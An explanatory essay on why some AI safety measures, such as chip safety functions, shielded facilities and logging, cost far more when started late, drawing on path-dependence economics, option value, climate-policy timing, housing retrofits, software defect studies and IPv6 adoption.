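# Which AI safety measures become much costlier if they are delayed

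## Why the start date of a safety measure can change its price

AI safety measures are the rules, devices, records and working practices that developers and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Delay raises the cost of some measures much more than others. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse a certain kind of request. Its staff can rewrite the model's instructions, adjust a filter, run some tests and release the change in about a week, whether they start now or next year. But if the company wants to house its most valuable systems in a building shielded against spies who pick up stray electronic signals, it will need years to find a site, secure a power supply, design the walls and cabling, vet the contractors and build. If it builds an ordinary data center first and decides to add shielding later, it may have to tear out much of what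 it just paid for.

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors specialized for the large amount of arithmetic this requires. Companies install them in data centers by the thousands. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Later stages adjust the result. An AI agent is a system that uses a model, software tools and online services to carry out multi-step tasks.

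A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. Chips stay in service for years, and few developers can afford to repeat a large pretraining run to add something they left out. Economists were studying decisions that are hard to reverse, in simpler technologies, long before people worried about AI.

### How early choices narrow later ones

Path dependence means that earlier choices or events limit which options are available or affordable later. Lock-in is a state in which leaving an established technology or rule costs more than most users will pay, even if a better one exists. The standard example of both is the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still use this layout when nothing in their engineering requires it.

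His answer starts with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that avoided jamming altogether were reaching the market, some with more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

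David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's layout from the beginning. A typewriter was now worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys, a condition he called technical interrelatedness. Each newly trained QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each machine sold made QWERTY a better skill to learn, so the whole system grew cheaper to use as it spread. Manufacturers could by then change the keys on their machines cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the layout typists already knew.

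Durability alone is a weaker obstacle to later change than the need for compatibility. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses railway track to show the difference. *Path Dependence* notes that old equipment may stay in use simply because its owner has already paid for it, but that this effect ends when the equipment wears out. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways near Newcastle, has outlived all the equipment that first used it. Engineers have mostly favored a broader gauge, but over half the world's railways use this one because new wheels must fit old track and new track must fit old wheels. The same distinction applies to AI. A chip that lacks some safety function will eventually be replaced by one that can have it, but a message format that thousands of companies' software depends on may stay in use indefinitely.

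### A market with two technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a small mathematical model of this mechanism. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer must choose on arrival and cannot switch later. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people adopt it.

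A numerical example that Puffert adapted from Arthur illustrates the effect. With no earlier adopters, a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. For a buyer who prefers B, A is worth 8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) and B is worth 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B), so she chooses A once it leads by more than 20 adopters. In general, the critical lead is the initial difference in value divided by the value each adopter adds, here 2 ÷ 0.1. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a simulation paper, gives the derivation in symbols.

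| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to a buyer who prefers B | Value of B to her | Her choice | Subsidy that would keep her on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 12 | B | none |
| 35 | 20 | 11.5 | 12 | B | none |
| 45 | 20 | 12.5 | 12 | A | just over 0.5 |
| 120 | 20 | 20 | 12 | A | just over 8 |
| 520 | 20 | 60 | 12 | A | just over 48 |

While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, buyers follow their own tastes and the lead changes at random. Once one leads by more than 20, everybody chooses it and its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to take the whole market eventually, though nobody can predict which. By standard random-walk mathematics, lock-in from a level start takes about 400 adoptions on average, and a head start of ten adopters raises A's chance of winning from one in two to about three in four.

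The last column of the table shows how delay raises the price of keeping B in use. Before A reaches the critical lead, a policymaker who wants B to survive doesn't need to subsidize the buyers who prefer it. Soon afterwards, a small subsidy is enough to keep them. By the time A leads by 500, the subsidy has to be nearly five times what B was worth to the first buyer who preferred it, and even that keeps only the buyers who prefer B. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift such an outcome.

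He also built a version in which all buyers are alike and the market ends up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B is worth only 4 but gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later buyer chooses A too and B never gets a user. With 30 adopters each, B would have been worth as much as A, and with 90 each, it would have been worth 31 against A's 19.

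Arthur stated that these results assume buyers cannot wait, their payoff does not depend on what later buyers do, and nobody owns A or B or can cut its price to win early customers. He also noted that the two technologies may share the market if the gains from adoption level off. The model shows how lock-in can happen, but only evidence can show whether it has happened in a given industry, and the evidence for the most famous case turned out to be poor.

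### The quarrel over QWERTY

David had treated it as established that a better keyboard than QWERTY existed. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and wartime US Navy experiments had supposedly shown that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY.

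The two economists retold the story for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They had trouble finding the Navy report, and eventually located a copy with a Dvorak enthusiasts' organization. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard had gained 75 percent in speed, against 28 percent for eighteen typists who took further training on QWERTY. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

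Strong ran his own trial in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that, they improved more slowly than a matched group who practiced more on QWERTY. Strong advised the government not to switch.

This refutes the ten-day payback claim but is weaker evidence against David's account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. But as Puffert points out, they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over, whereas David showed that outside schools were teaching QWERTY. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) agrees with the critics about quality and describes the layout and its foreign variants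 as efficient adaptations to users' needs. A fair reading is that accidents of timing may well have helped QWERTY win, and that the world probably lost little as a result.

Videocassettes are an even worse example of lock-in, although Betamax is popularly thought to have been the better format and to have lost to VHS by bad luck. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS then arrived with a larger cassette and longer recording times, and outsold Betamax within months. Betamax's lead did not lock the market in, even though compatibility had strong advantages, because VHS offered something buyers wanted.

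The same article, published in 1995, contains their more general objection. Some path dependence does no harm, because the path taken was as good as any other. Some leads to regret, but only because people later learned things that nobody could have known when they chose. In their view, path dependence is a failure only when a better and feasible option existed, someone knew or could have found out that it was better, and people still took the worse path. They call this third-degree path dependence and think it is rare, since anyone who sees the better option has a reason to act on it. For instance, the owner of Arthur's technology B could sell at a loss to the first buyers and earn the money back later. They add that if arranging a switch would cost more than it gained, staying put is the efficient choice.

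Proponents of path dependence have not conceded the point. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replied that the policy implications are subtler than his critics assumed. Puffert argues that people usually have poor foresight about new and unproven products, and that lock-in may occur before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

The objection sets a useful but demanding standard for claims about AI. Anyone who says that delay will lock in a bad result should name the better option, give evidence that it is better by more than it costs, and identify who could adopt it with what they know today. Evidence that a safer design is losing ground, or that changing course looks expensive, is not enough. The claim also needs an explanation of why nobody will fix the problem later for profit. This is easier to explain for safety than for keyboards,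 because a firm with a better keyboard can sell it, while a firm that spends heavily to keep dangerous model weights from thieves protects many people who will never pay it.

Liebowitz and Margolis were also judging past decisions, and a planner faces forward. If retrofitting a fleet of chips will cost ten times what building in the function would have cost, the planner needs to know that, whether or not some later economist would call the omission a market failure. (To retrofit is to add a feature to something already built, sold or in use.)

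### Collingridge's dilemma

Puffert's remark about foresight leads to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, but people do not yet understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

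For example, a few companies are now experimenting with ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another. With so few companies involved, they could agree on almost any scheme in a few meetings, but they have seen little of the fraud and confusion it is supposed to prevent. After some years of incidents, they would know much better what the scheme should do, but by then every bank, shop and government office that deals with agents might have to change its software.

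A rule written in ignorance can itself become locked in, and removing a bad standard that everyone has adopted is as hard as adding a missing one. The dilemma is therefore not an argument for acting early on every measure, though it is sometimes taken as one. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct. For AI, that favors modest early steps, such as leaving room in a message format for a field whose contents people can settle later, over detailed requirements set before anyone has the experience to write them.

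Control does not always become harder with time. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists path dependence and lock-in among the social forces that will shape the spread of AI, but he also lists organized opposition and expects some trajectories to branch or reverse. A serious accident can make a measure politically possible when no one would have funded it the year before, though its engineering may have become more expensive in the meantime.

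### Four sources of rising cost

What exactly makes a late start dearer? For AI safety measures most of the increase comes from four sources.

One is a growing installed base, meaning all the units of a technology already in use, which a late measure must replace, modify or exempt. If a chip maker adds a function to its next design, it pays for the engineering once and then a little for each chip. To add the function to chips it has already sold, it must also reach every owner, and some chips may not accept the change. The cost rises with sales and falls as old units retire, so it depends heavily on whether the equipment lasts three years or thirty. The base can also consist of trained people and settled habits, as with the typists.

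When a measure has a long lead time, meaning a long interval between deciding on it and having it work, delay can do harm without raising the budget. A secure building that takes four years to finish may cost much the same whether construction starts this year or next, so the risk of waiting doesn't appear in its budget. But if the building is needed in three years, no amount of money will have it ready, and harm can occur before it is finished. The clearest example is protection against the most capable states, which depends on special facilities.

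Coordination becomes harder as the number of users grows. If organizations settle a shared rule pair by pair, five of them need ten agreements and fifty need 1,225. A standards body can greatly reduce that number by giving everyone one text to accept, but it cannot make them all adopt it on the same day, and those who adopt it first may be unable to communicate with those who have not. This is Arthur's mechanism again, because a protocol's value to each user depends on who else uses it.

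Finally, delay can lead to the loss of records or secrets that nobody can recover. A company that did not log what its agents did in March cannot get those logs in June. If thieves copied a model's weights last night, better security will protect the next model but not that one. In these cases the measure often costs little before the loss, and its cost does not rise afterward, but it is then useless for that record or secret.

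Many measures involve more than one of these factors. For example, a function in AI chips has a lead time while engineers design it, has an installed base once the chips ship, and needs coordination if several countries are to trust its readings. The rule about the chatbot doesn't involve any of them much, so delaying it hardly changes its cost.

### Lock-in on a longer scale

The costs discussed so far run over years or decades, but some writers on AI use the same vocabulary for effects that last far longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events within our lifetimes could shape the future for as long as civilization lasts. He means effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that persist for a meaningful fraction of civilization's whole span, and that change, in a predictable direction, how good we should expect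 the future to be.

MacAskill describes several ways that values could become locked in. A dominant power might train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors have not drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design the next generation to share their values. A government sure of ten years in power might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. He estimates that the range of possible values for the future will narrow by about a third this century.

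Ordinary lock-in can be reversed at a price, even if few will pay it. Countries can change a railway gauge, and companies can scrap chips. In MacAskill's central cases, lock-in lasts because the people in control never want to change course, whatever the price, even though they could. His argument also needs evidence about whether institutions can resist change for thousands of years, which the history of typewriters doesn't provide. A missing log or an unshielded building can be very expensive to fix yet have no effect on the far future, so a planner can rank measures like logging and shielding without taking a view on his thesis. The two kinds of lock-in overlap where a measure determines who controls the most powerful systems. Stolen weights are an ordinary irreversible loss to the company that trained the model, and they could also let someone gain the first ten years.

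## How to estimate what a delay costs

Growing stocks of equipment, long lead times, harder coordination and lost records can all make a measure more expensive to start late, but a planner with a limited budget needs to know by how much. The cost of delay is the extra cost and expected harm of starting a measure at a later date instead of an earlier one, minus any savings and the value of anything learned by waiting. A worthwhile measure may still have a low cost of delay, in which case it can wait while the money goes to something more urgent.

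### The estimate, step by step

A planner first needs to define the measure narrowly enough to price it. An engineer can price one particular part in every chip sold after a given date, but not "safer AI chips" in general. The planner also needs the date by which the measure has to work and two start dates to compare, such as now and a year from now.

The planner next estimates the cost of building the measure in from the beginning and the cost of retrofitting it. The retrofit cost should include lost working time and the replacement of any units that cannot take the change. It applies to every unit in use, so the planner has to project how many there will be at the later date, adding expected sales to the current number and subtracting the units that owners will retire.

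Some harm during a delay is permanent, such as gaps in the record because nobody kept logs. Other harm stops once the measure works, such as fraud committed through unprotected systems. The planner multiplies the size of each harm by its probability and is careful to count it only once, since a theft of model weights could easily fit both categories.

Against all this stand the benefits of waiting. Money not yet spent earns interest, and the equipment may get cheaper. The wait may also show that the measure is unnecessary or needs a different design. Put together, the estimate is:

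D = (K₁ − K₀) + L + H − S − V

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the chip example that follows |
|---|---|---|
| D | Cost of delay | $4.0bn × q − $2.2bn |
| K₀ | Cost of the whole measure if work starts now | $2.2bn |
| K₁ | Cost of the whole measure if work starts later | $4.0bn |
| L | Expected losses that nobody can recover | none |
| H | Expected harm during the wait | none at first |
| S | What postponement saves even if nobody learns anything | none |
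| V | What the planner expects to save by learning during the wait | $4.0bn × (1 − q) |
| q | Chance that the measure proves necessary | left open |

If D is positive, starting now is cheaper. For equipment that stays in use throughout the wait, K₁ − K₀ is (r − b) × (N₁ − N₀). Here b is the cost per unit of building the measure in, r is the cost per unit of retrofitting it, and N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of units in use at the early and late dates.

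### A safety part for a growing stock of chips

Suppose one million AI chips are in use and the stock will double in a year. (All the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A safety part costs $200 per chip if the factory builds it in and $2,000 if technicians add it afterwards. In a year, the planner will find out whether the part is necessary. If it is, every chip must have it.

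Doing everything now costs $2.2bn: $2.0bn to retrofit the existing million chips and $0.2bn to build the part into the next million. Waiting costs $4.0bn if the part proves necessary and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is $4.0bn × q, where q is the probability that the part proves necessary. Doing everything now is cheaper than waiting when q is above 0.55.

However, the planner could put the part into new chips only, and retrofit the old million later if necessary. This costs $0.2bn now plus an expected $2.0bn × q, which is less than the expected cost of waiting whenever q is above 0.10 (the built-in price divided by the retrofit price). If there is no harm in the meantime, fitting new chips only also has a lower expected cost than full action at any q below 1, because retrofitting an old chip costs $2,000 whether technicians do it this year or next.

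The expected cost therefore depends a good deal on how the measure is defined. At q = 0.3, a planner who considered only "the part in every chip" would wait, at an expected cost of $1.2bn. Splitting the measure into new and old chips would reduce that to $0.8bn.

The estimate should also include harm during the delay. Suppose that, if the part is necessary, each chip without it causes $4,000 of harm per year of use. If the stock grows steadily, an average of 1.5 million chips are in use during the year, so waiting leads to $6bn of harm. Fitting the part only to new chips leaves the old million unprotected, which leads to $4bn of harm. Fitting it to every chip prevents all of the harm, provided technicians can reach the old chips at once.

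| q | Wait, no harm | New chips only, no harm | Wait, with harm | New chips only, with harm | All chips now, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | $0.12bn | $0.26bn | $0.30bn | $0.38bn | $2.2bn |
| 0.20 | $0.8bn | $0.6bn | $2.0bn | $1.4bn | $2.2bn |
| 0.50 | $2.0bn | $1.2bn | $5.0bn | $3.2bn | $2.2bn |
| 0.80 | $3.2bn | $1.8bn | $8.0bn | $5.0bn | $2.2bn |

Fitting new chips now beats waiting when q is above 0.05, down from 0.10. Full action beats waiting when q is above 0.22 and becomes the cheapest plan when q is above 1/3. In this example, the growing stock of chips is enough to justify fitting new ones now, but only harm during the wait can justify retrofitting old ones immediately.

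Interest makes little difference over one year. At 5 percent, the threshold for fitting new chips in the harmless case rises from 0.10 to about 0.105. The assumption that the planner will learn the truth within the year matters far more. If the planner learns nothing in that time and then fits the part anyway, waiting has cost $1.8bn.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) brought the idea into environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later restated the 1974 paper's problem using a tract of land that its owner can develop now or next year. Development is permanent, and by next year the owner will know what each use of the land is worth.

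Suppose developed land is worth 10, while preserved land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. An owner who uses the average value of preserved land, which is 8, develops at once. An owner who waits to learn the actual value can develop if it is 0 and preserve if it is 16, for an average of 13. The extra 3 is the value of the information, which an owner loses by building first. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the lost income from development is less than 3. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the averages.

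Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to invest in factories, workers or new products. Pindyck (1990) gave a simple example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 to build and will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is worth $386 today, so the option to wait is worth $86.

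Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of option value are the same. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a flaw in his proof, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derived the exact relation between them. In the widget factory example, if the company waited a year but learned nothing, its $300 profit would come a year late and be worth $273 today. Learning the price first raises that to $386, so the information is worth about $114. Earning the profit late costs about $27, which leaves Pindyck's net gain of $86 after rounding. Arrow and Fisher's concept corresponds to the $114, and Dixit and Pindyck's to the $86.

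Planners can easily double-count the benefit of waiting. In the delay formula, V is the full value of the information, and the costs and savings of postponement are separate terms. Also subtracting a Dixit-Pindyck option value removes much of the same benefit again. Traeger gives the correct rule, which is that a project should go ahead now only if its expected net value exceeds the value of learning plus the value of being able to do it later anyway.

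Option value can be large. McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under ordinary assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But in the widget factory example, building costs $800 whether the company acts now or later. If a year's delay raised that cost above $990, an increase of about a quarter, the company would do better to build at once. In the chip example, delay multiplies the cost of protecting a new chip by ten. Results from the investment literature therefore apply best to measures whose cost is stable, which were already the least worrying to delay.

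### Irreversibility on both sides

Some harms from AI are permanent, as people who favor early action often point out, and some spending cannot be recovered. If the planner in the chip example spends $2.2bn and the part proves useless, most of that money is gone, and the chips may carry a useless component for years. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes both effects for pollution. A power company cannot recover the money it spent on expensive filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act early, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years after emissions fall. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

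Pindyck then modeled a permanent cut in emissions whose cost the government cannot recover, while the social cost of the pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. In this model, the government should act only when that social cost reaches some multiple of the level at which an ordinary calculation would justify the cut. The multiple grows with the uncertainty. His formula gives a multiple of two when the interest rate is 4 percent and the social cost has no upward trend but swings by about 20 percent a year. This is a serious argument for waiting, though the model again holds the cost of acting fixed.

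Whether to start small depends on what it costs to add more later. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility usually favors a smaller first step than a short-sighted planner would take. But if each later enlargement carries a fixed cost, the best first step may be smaller, larger or the same. Fitting only new chips works well in the example because the retrofit price per chip doesn't depend on how many chips technicians retrofit at once. If they had to shut down a whole data center to retrofit even one chip, retrofitting all of them in a single visit would look better.

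People often argue for waiting because technology will be cheaper later, but whether waiting saves money depends on why prices fall. If they fall because other industries are improving the components, a planner can save money by waiting. If they fall only because people get better at building the technology, someone has to start building it before it gets cheaper. In climate economics, *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) concludes that positive interest rates and economic growth favor later action and that climate damage favors earlier action, but that learning by doing can favor either, depending on how it lowers costs.

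### Why a dearer and slower measure may come first

Planners can put measures in the wrong order if they start with whatever prevents the most harm per dollar. Governments have often chosen climate measures that way, using charts that rank each option by its cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) gives a numerical example in which it is better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne in industry than $15 to avoid one in buildings.

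The result depends on two features of their model. Cutting emissions requires long-lived equipment, and building that equipment in a hurry costs more per unit because skilled workers and production lines are scarce. A sector with much expensive work ahead of it should therefore start early and spread the work out. The $25 pays for both the avoided tonne and equipment that someone would otherwise have to install later in a rush. The three economists add, on the economics site VoxEU, that even an option at $100 a tonne may be right while others are available at $20, if it prevents such a rush.

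Early spending of this kind may achieve little at first. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared their model with an older type in which society can choose any level of emissions each year, whatever it did the year before. Under the best plan in the older model, society spends $100bn in the first year and cuts emissions almost immediately by as much as 12 billion tonnes, about 40 percent of the world's total. Under the best plan in their model, it spends $300bn in the first year and cuts less than one billion tonnes. They describe the figures as illustrative, but anyone judging a slow program by its first-year results should expect similarly small results for the money.

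An earlier and simpler model shows the timing more clearly. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, imagined an economy that emits 5 billion tonnes a year and wants to cut that by 3.75 billion by 2050. A cheap measure costs $30 a tonne and can avoid up to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 25 years to reach that level. A second measure costs $60 a tonne and can avoid up to 3.5 billion, but takes 70 years to get there. The expensive measure must supply the 2.25 billion tonnes that the cheap one can't, which takes 45 years at 50 million tonnes of new capacity a year. So the expensive measure starts in 2006 and the cheap one in 2026.

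The two economists also considered a government that plans only for an interim target in 2020. It would rely on the cheap measure and spend $28bn by then, against $112bn for a government that also plans for 2050. Both would meet the 2020 target. But by 2050 the short-sighted government could avoid at most 3 billion tonnes a year, and would miss the 2050 target however much it spent.

This reversal of the order holds when the goal is to reach a certain level by a certain date. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte found that if the goal is instead to cap total emissions over the whole period, the cheap measure never starts after the expensive one, because a tonne counts the same whenever it is emitted. AI safety has goals of both kinds. A shielded building for future models has to be ready by some date and prevents little harm before then. Better logs are useful from the day they start. A developer that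 can afford both should start the building early without postponing the logs.

The case against ranking measures by unit cost is, if anything, stronger for AI than for climate. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so cost per tonne is at least a meaningful measure. A stolen model and a missing log have no common unit of harm, so any figure for "cost per unit of risk" depends on a guess about how they compare.

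### The latest start date

A measure's latest start date is the date it is needed minus its lead time and a safety margin. Suppose a developer wants a shielded building and a new logging system, both in service by January 2032. The building takes four years and needs a one-year margin because construction often overruns, so it must start by January 2027. The logging system takes six months and needs a three-month margin, so it must start by April 2031. Even if the building costs five times as much per incident prevented, it has to start more than four years earlier.

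The best time to start may be well before the latest start date. Work on the logging system could begin in April 2031 and still be ready for 2032, but the developer would have no records of earlier events. If investigators will want logs from 2028, the true need date is 2028. Similarly, in the chip example, the price of the safety part starts to rise as soon as the factory ships chips without it, even if the part isn't needed until much later.

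### How the estimates go wrong

The need date is usually a guess, and relying on a single date can make a costly delay look free. Suppose a planner assumes that the shielded building will be needed at the start of 2033. Without the safety margin, work can begin as late as January 2029, so waiting from 2027 until then appears to cost nothing. A planner who admits the uncertainty might see a 20 percent chance of needing the building by the start of 2031 and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. A building begun in January 2027 then has a 20 percent chance of being late, and one begun in January 2029 has a 50 percent chance. If being late costs $10bn, waiting those two years adds $3bn to the expected harm. The safety margin is a rough substitute for this calculation when nobody can assign probabilities to the dates.

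Estimates also tend to leave out exemptions. New rules often exempt equipment already in use, and a planner who expects this should not count the cost of a retrofit. In the chip example, a late rule that exempted all existing chips would reduce the $4.0bn bill to zero, but two million unprotected chips would stay in service until they wore out. If the part was necessary and each chip lasted another four years, harm of $4,000 a year would total $16,000 per chip, eight times the price of the retrofit, and none of it would appear in the budget. If the part was unnecessary, the exemption would have prevented a wasted expense.

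Estimates often omit administrative costs too. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte note that published climate estimates frequently cover only the technology or the project, not institutional obstacles or the cost of making agreements. For AI measures that several companies or governments must adopt together, these omitted costs could easily exceed the engineering cost.

Another mistake is to state an estimate more precisely than the evidence supports. No one can measure q, the probability that a new kind of safety part will prove necessary, and writing q = 0.37 doesn't improve the guess. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte recommend ranges instead of single best guesses. It also helps to work out how large q would have to be to change the decision. In the chip example without harm, the threshold for fitting new chips falls from 0.20 to 0.05 as the retrofit price rises from $1,000 to $4,000. A planner who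 thinks q is between 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore go ahead without refining the estimate of q or the retrofit price.

The decision is harder for the old chips, because retrofitting them at once pays only if the yearly harm per unprotected chip exceeds about $4,700 when q is 0.3, or about $1,300 when q is 0.6. If a planner can't tell whether the harm exceeds those figures, that is the one question that deserves further study, and the planner can start on the new chips in the meantime.

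## What late fixes cost in other technologies

The chip example used an invented ratio, in which fitting a safety part late cost ten times as much as building it in. Ratios from real industries range from about one to more than a hundred, and the highest have the weakest evidence. In some cases, researchers have priced both the early and the late version, but in others there is only a slow, unfinished replacement, and its cost has to be inferred from how long it is taking.

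### Low-carbon heating in British homes

In 2019 the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the UK government, recommended that no new homes be connected to the gas grid after 2025 at the latest. The committee wrote in *UK homes unfit for the challenges of climate change, CCC says* that designing a home properly from the outset is "far cheaper than retrofitting later". PITA's *government plans to ban new homes being connected to the gas grid* gives figures for low-carbon heating, which would cost £4,800 in a new home and £26,300 as a retrofit, about 5.5 times as much.

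Passive House Plus' *New housing should be to passive house standard* describes the £4,800 differently, as the extra cost of a very well insulated home compared with one that only just meets building regulations. If that is right, the two prices measure slightly different things. The extra cost leaves out what the builder would have spent anyway on a boiler and ordinary insulation, whereas the owner of a finished house has already paid for those and must buy their replacements in full. Both prices are also estimates for typical homes, not records of what owners paid. *The costs and benefits of tighter standards for new buildings* (Mactavish, Brylewski and colleagues, 2019) provided the committee with estimates of this kind.

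Taken at face value, these prices imply that if a country completes 200,000 homes a year to the old standard and must eventually convert them all, each year of delay adds £21,500 for every home built that year, or £4.3bn in total. As with the chips, the total grows because there are more homes to convert, even if the price per home never changes. Installing the heating during construction is cheaper on average if a home has more than an 18 percent chance of needing conversion. If conversion would come only after 20 years, interest at 3.5 percent raises that threshold to 36 percent, before counting any fuel saved in the meantime.

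However, 200,000 homes is less than 1 percent of the UK's existing 29 million, so a prompt rule for new homes stops the problem from growing but leaves nearly all of it in place. The committee also complained that the government's "chopping and changing" of policy had left too few people with the skills to design and install the new systems. A government that starts early can lose some of the benefit if it later changes policy.

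### Software errors found late

Programmers have long believed that an error found late costs far more to fix than one found early. The software engineer Barry Boehm published this claim in 1976 and developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, using data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defense contractor TRW. For large projects, his chart shows the cost of a fix growing about 100-fold before the customer receives the software. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work. Changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

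Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and the stages at which each error arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test session by the number of errors it removed. The table gives some of the median times per error, in minutes.

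| Where the error arose | Removed at the first review | Removed when testing single components | Removed when testing components together | Removed when testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Most late fixes took a little longer than early ones, but no increase was 100-fold. The differences were too small or too uncertain to pass the researchers' statistical tests in every group of comparisons except one, a threefold rise for planning errors found in component tests. Slow fixes followed a similar pattern. Developers completed 90 percent of fixes for requirements errors within 42 minutes at the first review and within 126 minutes in whole-system tests. The times varied so much that a doubling is still possible, but the study is strong evidence against a curve like Boehm's for projects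 of this kind.

Boehm's projects were large systems from the punch-card era, while the median project in the newer study had six people and lasted 61 days. Boehm himself had found a flatter curve for small projects. It is also unclear in some of his sources whether "cost" means working time or money. All 171 teams in the newer study used the Team Software Process, a method designed to catch errors early. Two of the study's four authors worked for the organization that developed and promoted it.

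The newer study also covers only the period before delivery. After delivery, a team may have to update every customer's copy of a program instead of just its own. A 1995 report from the telecoms manufacturer Nortel found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system tests. At workshops on software defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as before, but Menzies and colleagues could not check either figure because the raw data were never published.

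A software project's size alone does not seem to make the cost of fixes rise steeply. On a missile defense system with a million lines of code, changes to the design took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing, and the cost of fixes rose slowly during those stages. Boehm attributed this to the developers dealing with the riskiest parts of the overall structure first. If he was right, the cost of a late fix depends more on how much other work relies on the faulty part than on when someone finds the error.

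### Protocols that need both ends to change

A protocol is a set of rules that separate systems use to exchange messages. A company can rewrite its own program quickly, but it gains little from a new protocol until the companies it communicates with also adopt it.

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, or IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers realized in the early 1990s that this would be too few, and published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, in 1995. Three decades later, Google reports that only about half of its users reach it over IPv6.

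IPv6 has spread slowly mainly because a device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Early adopters therefore had to do the extra work of running both versions, and could reach almost nobody new by doing so. Networks that were short of addresses had an easier remedy in address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address and which a network can set up without anyone else's cooperation. Old equipment explains little of the delay, because owners have replaced most of their computers and routers several times since 1995, and new models have supported IPv6 for years.

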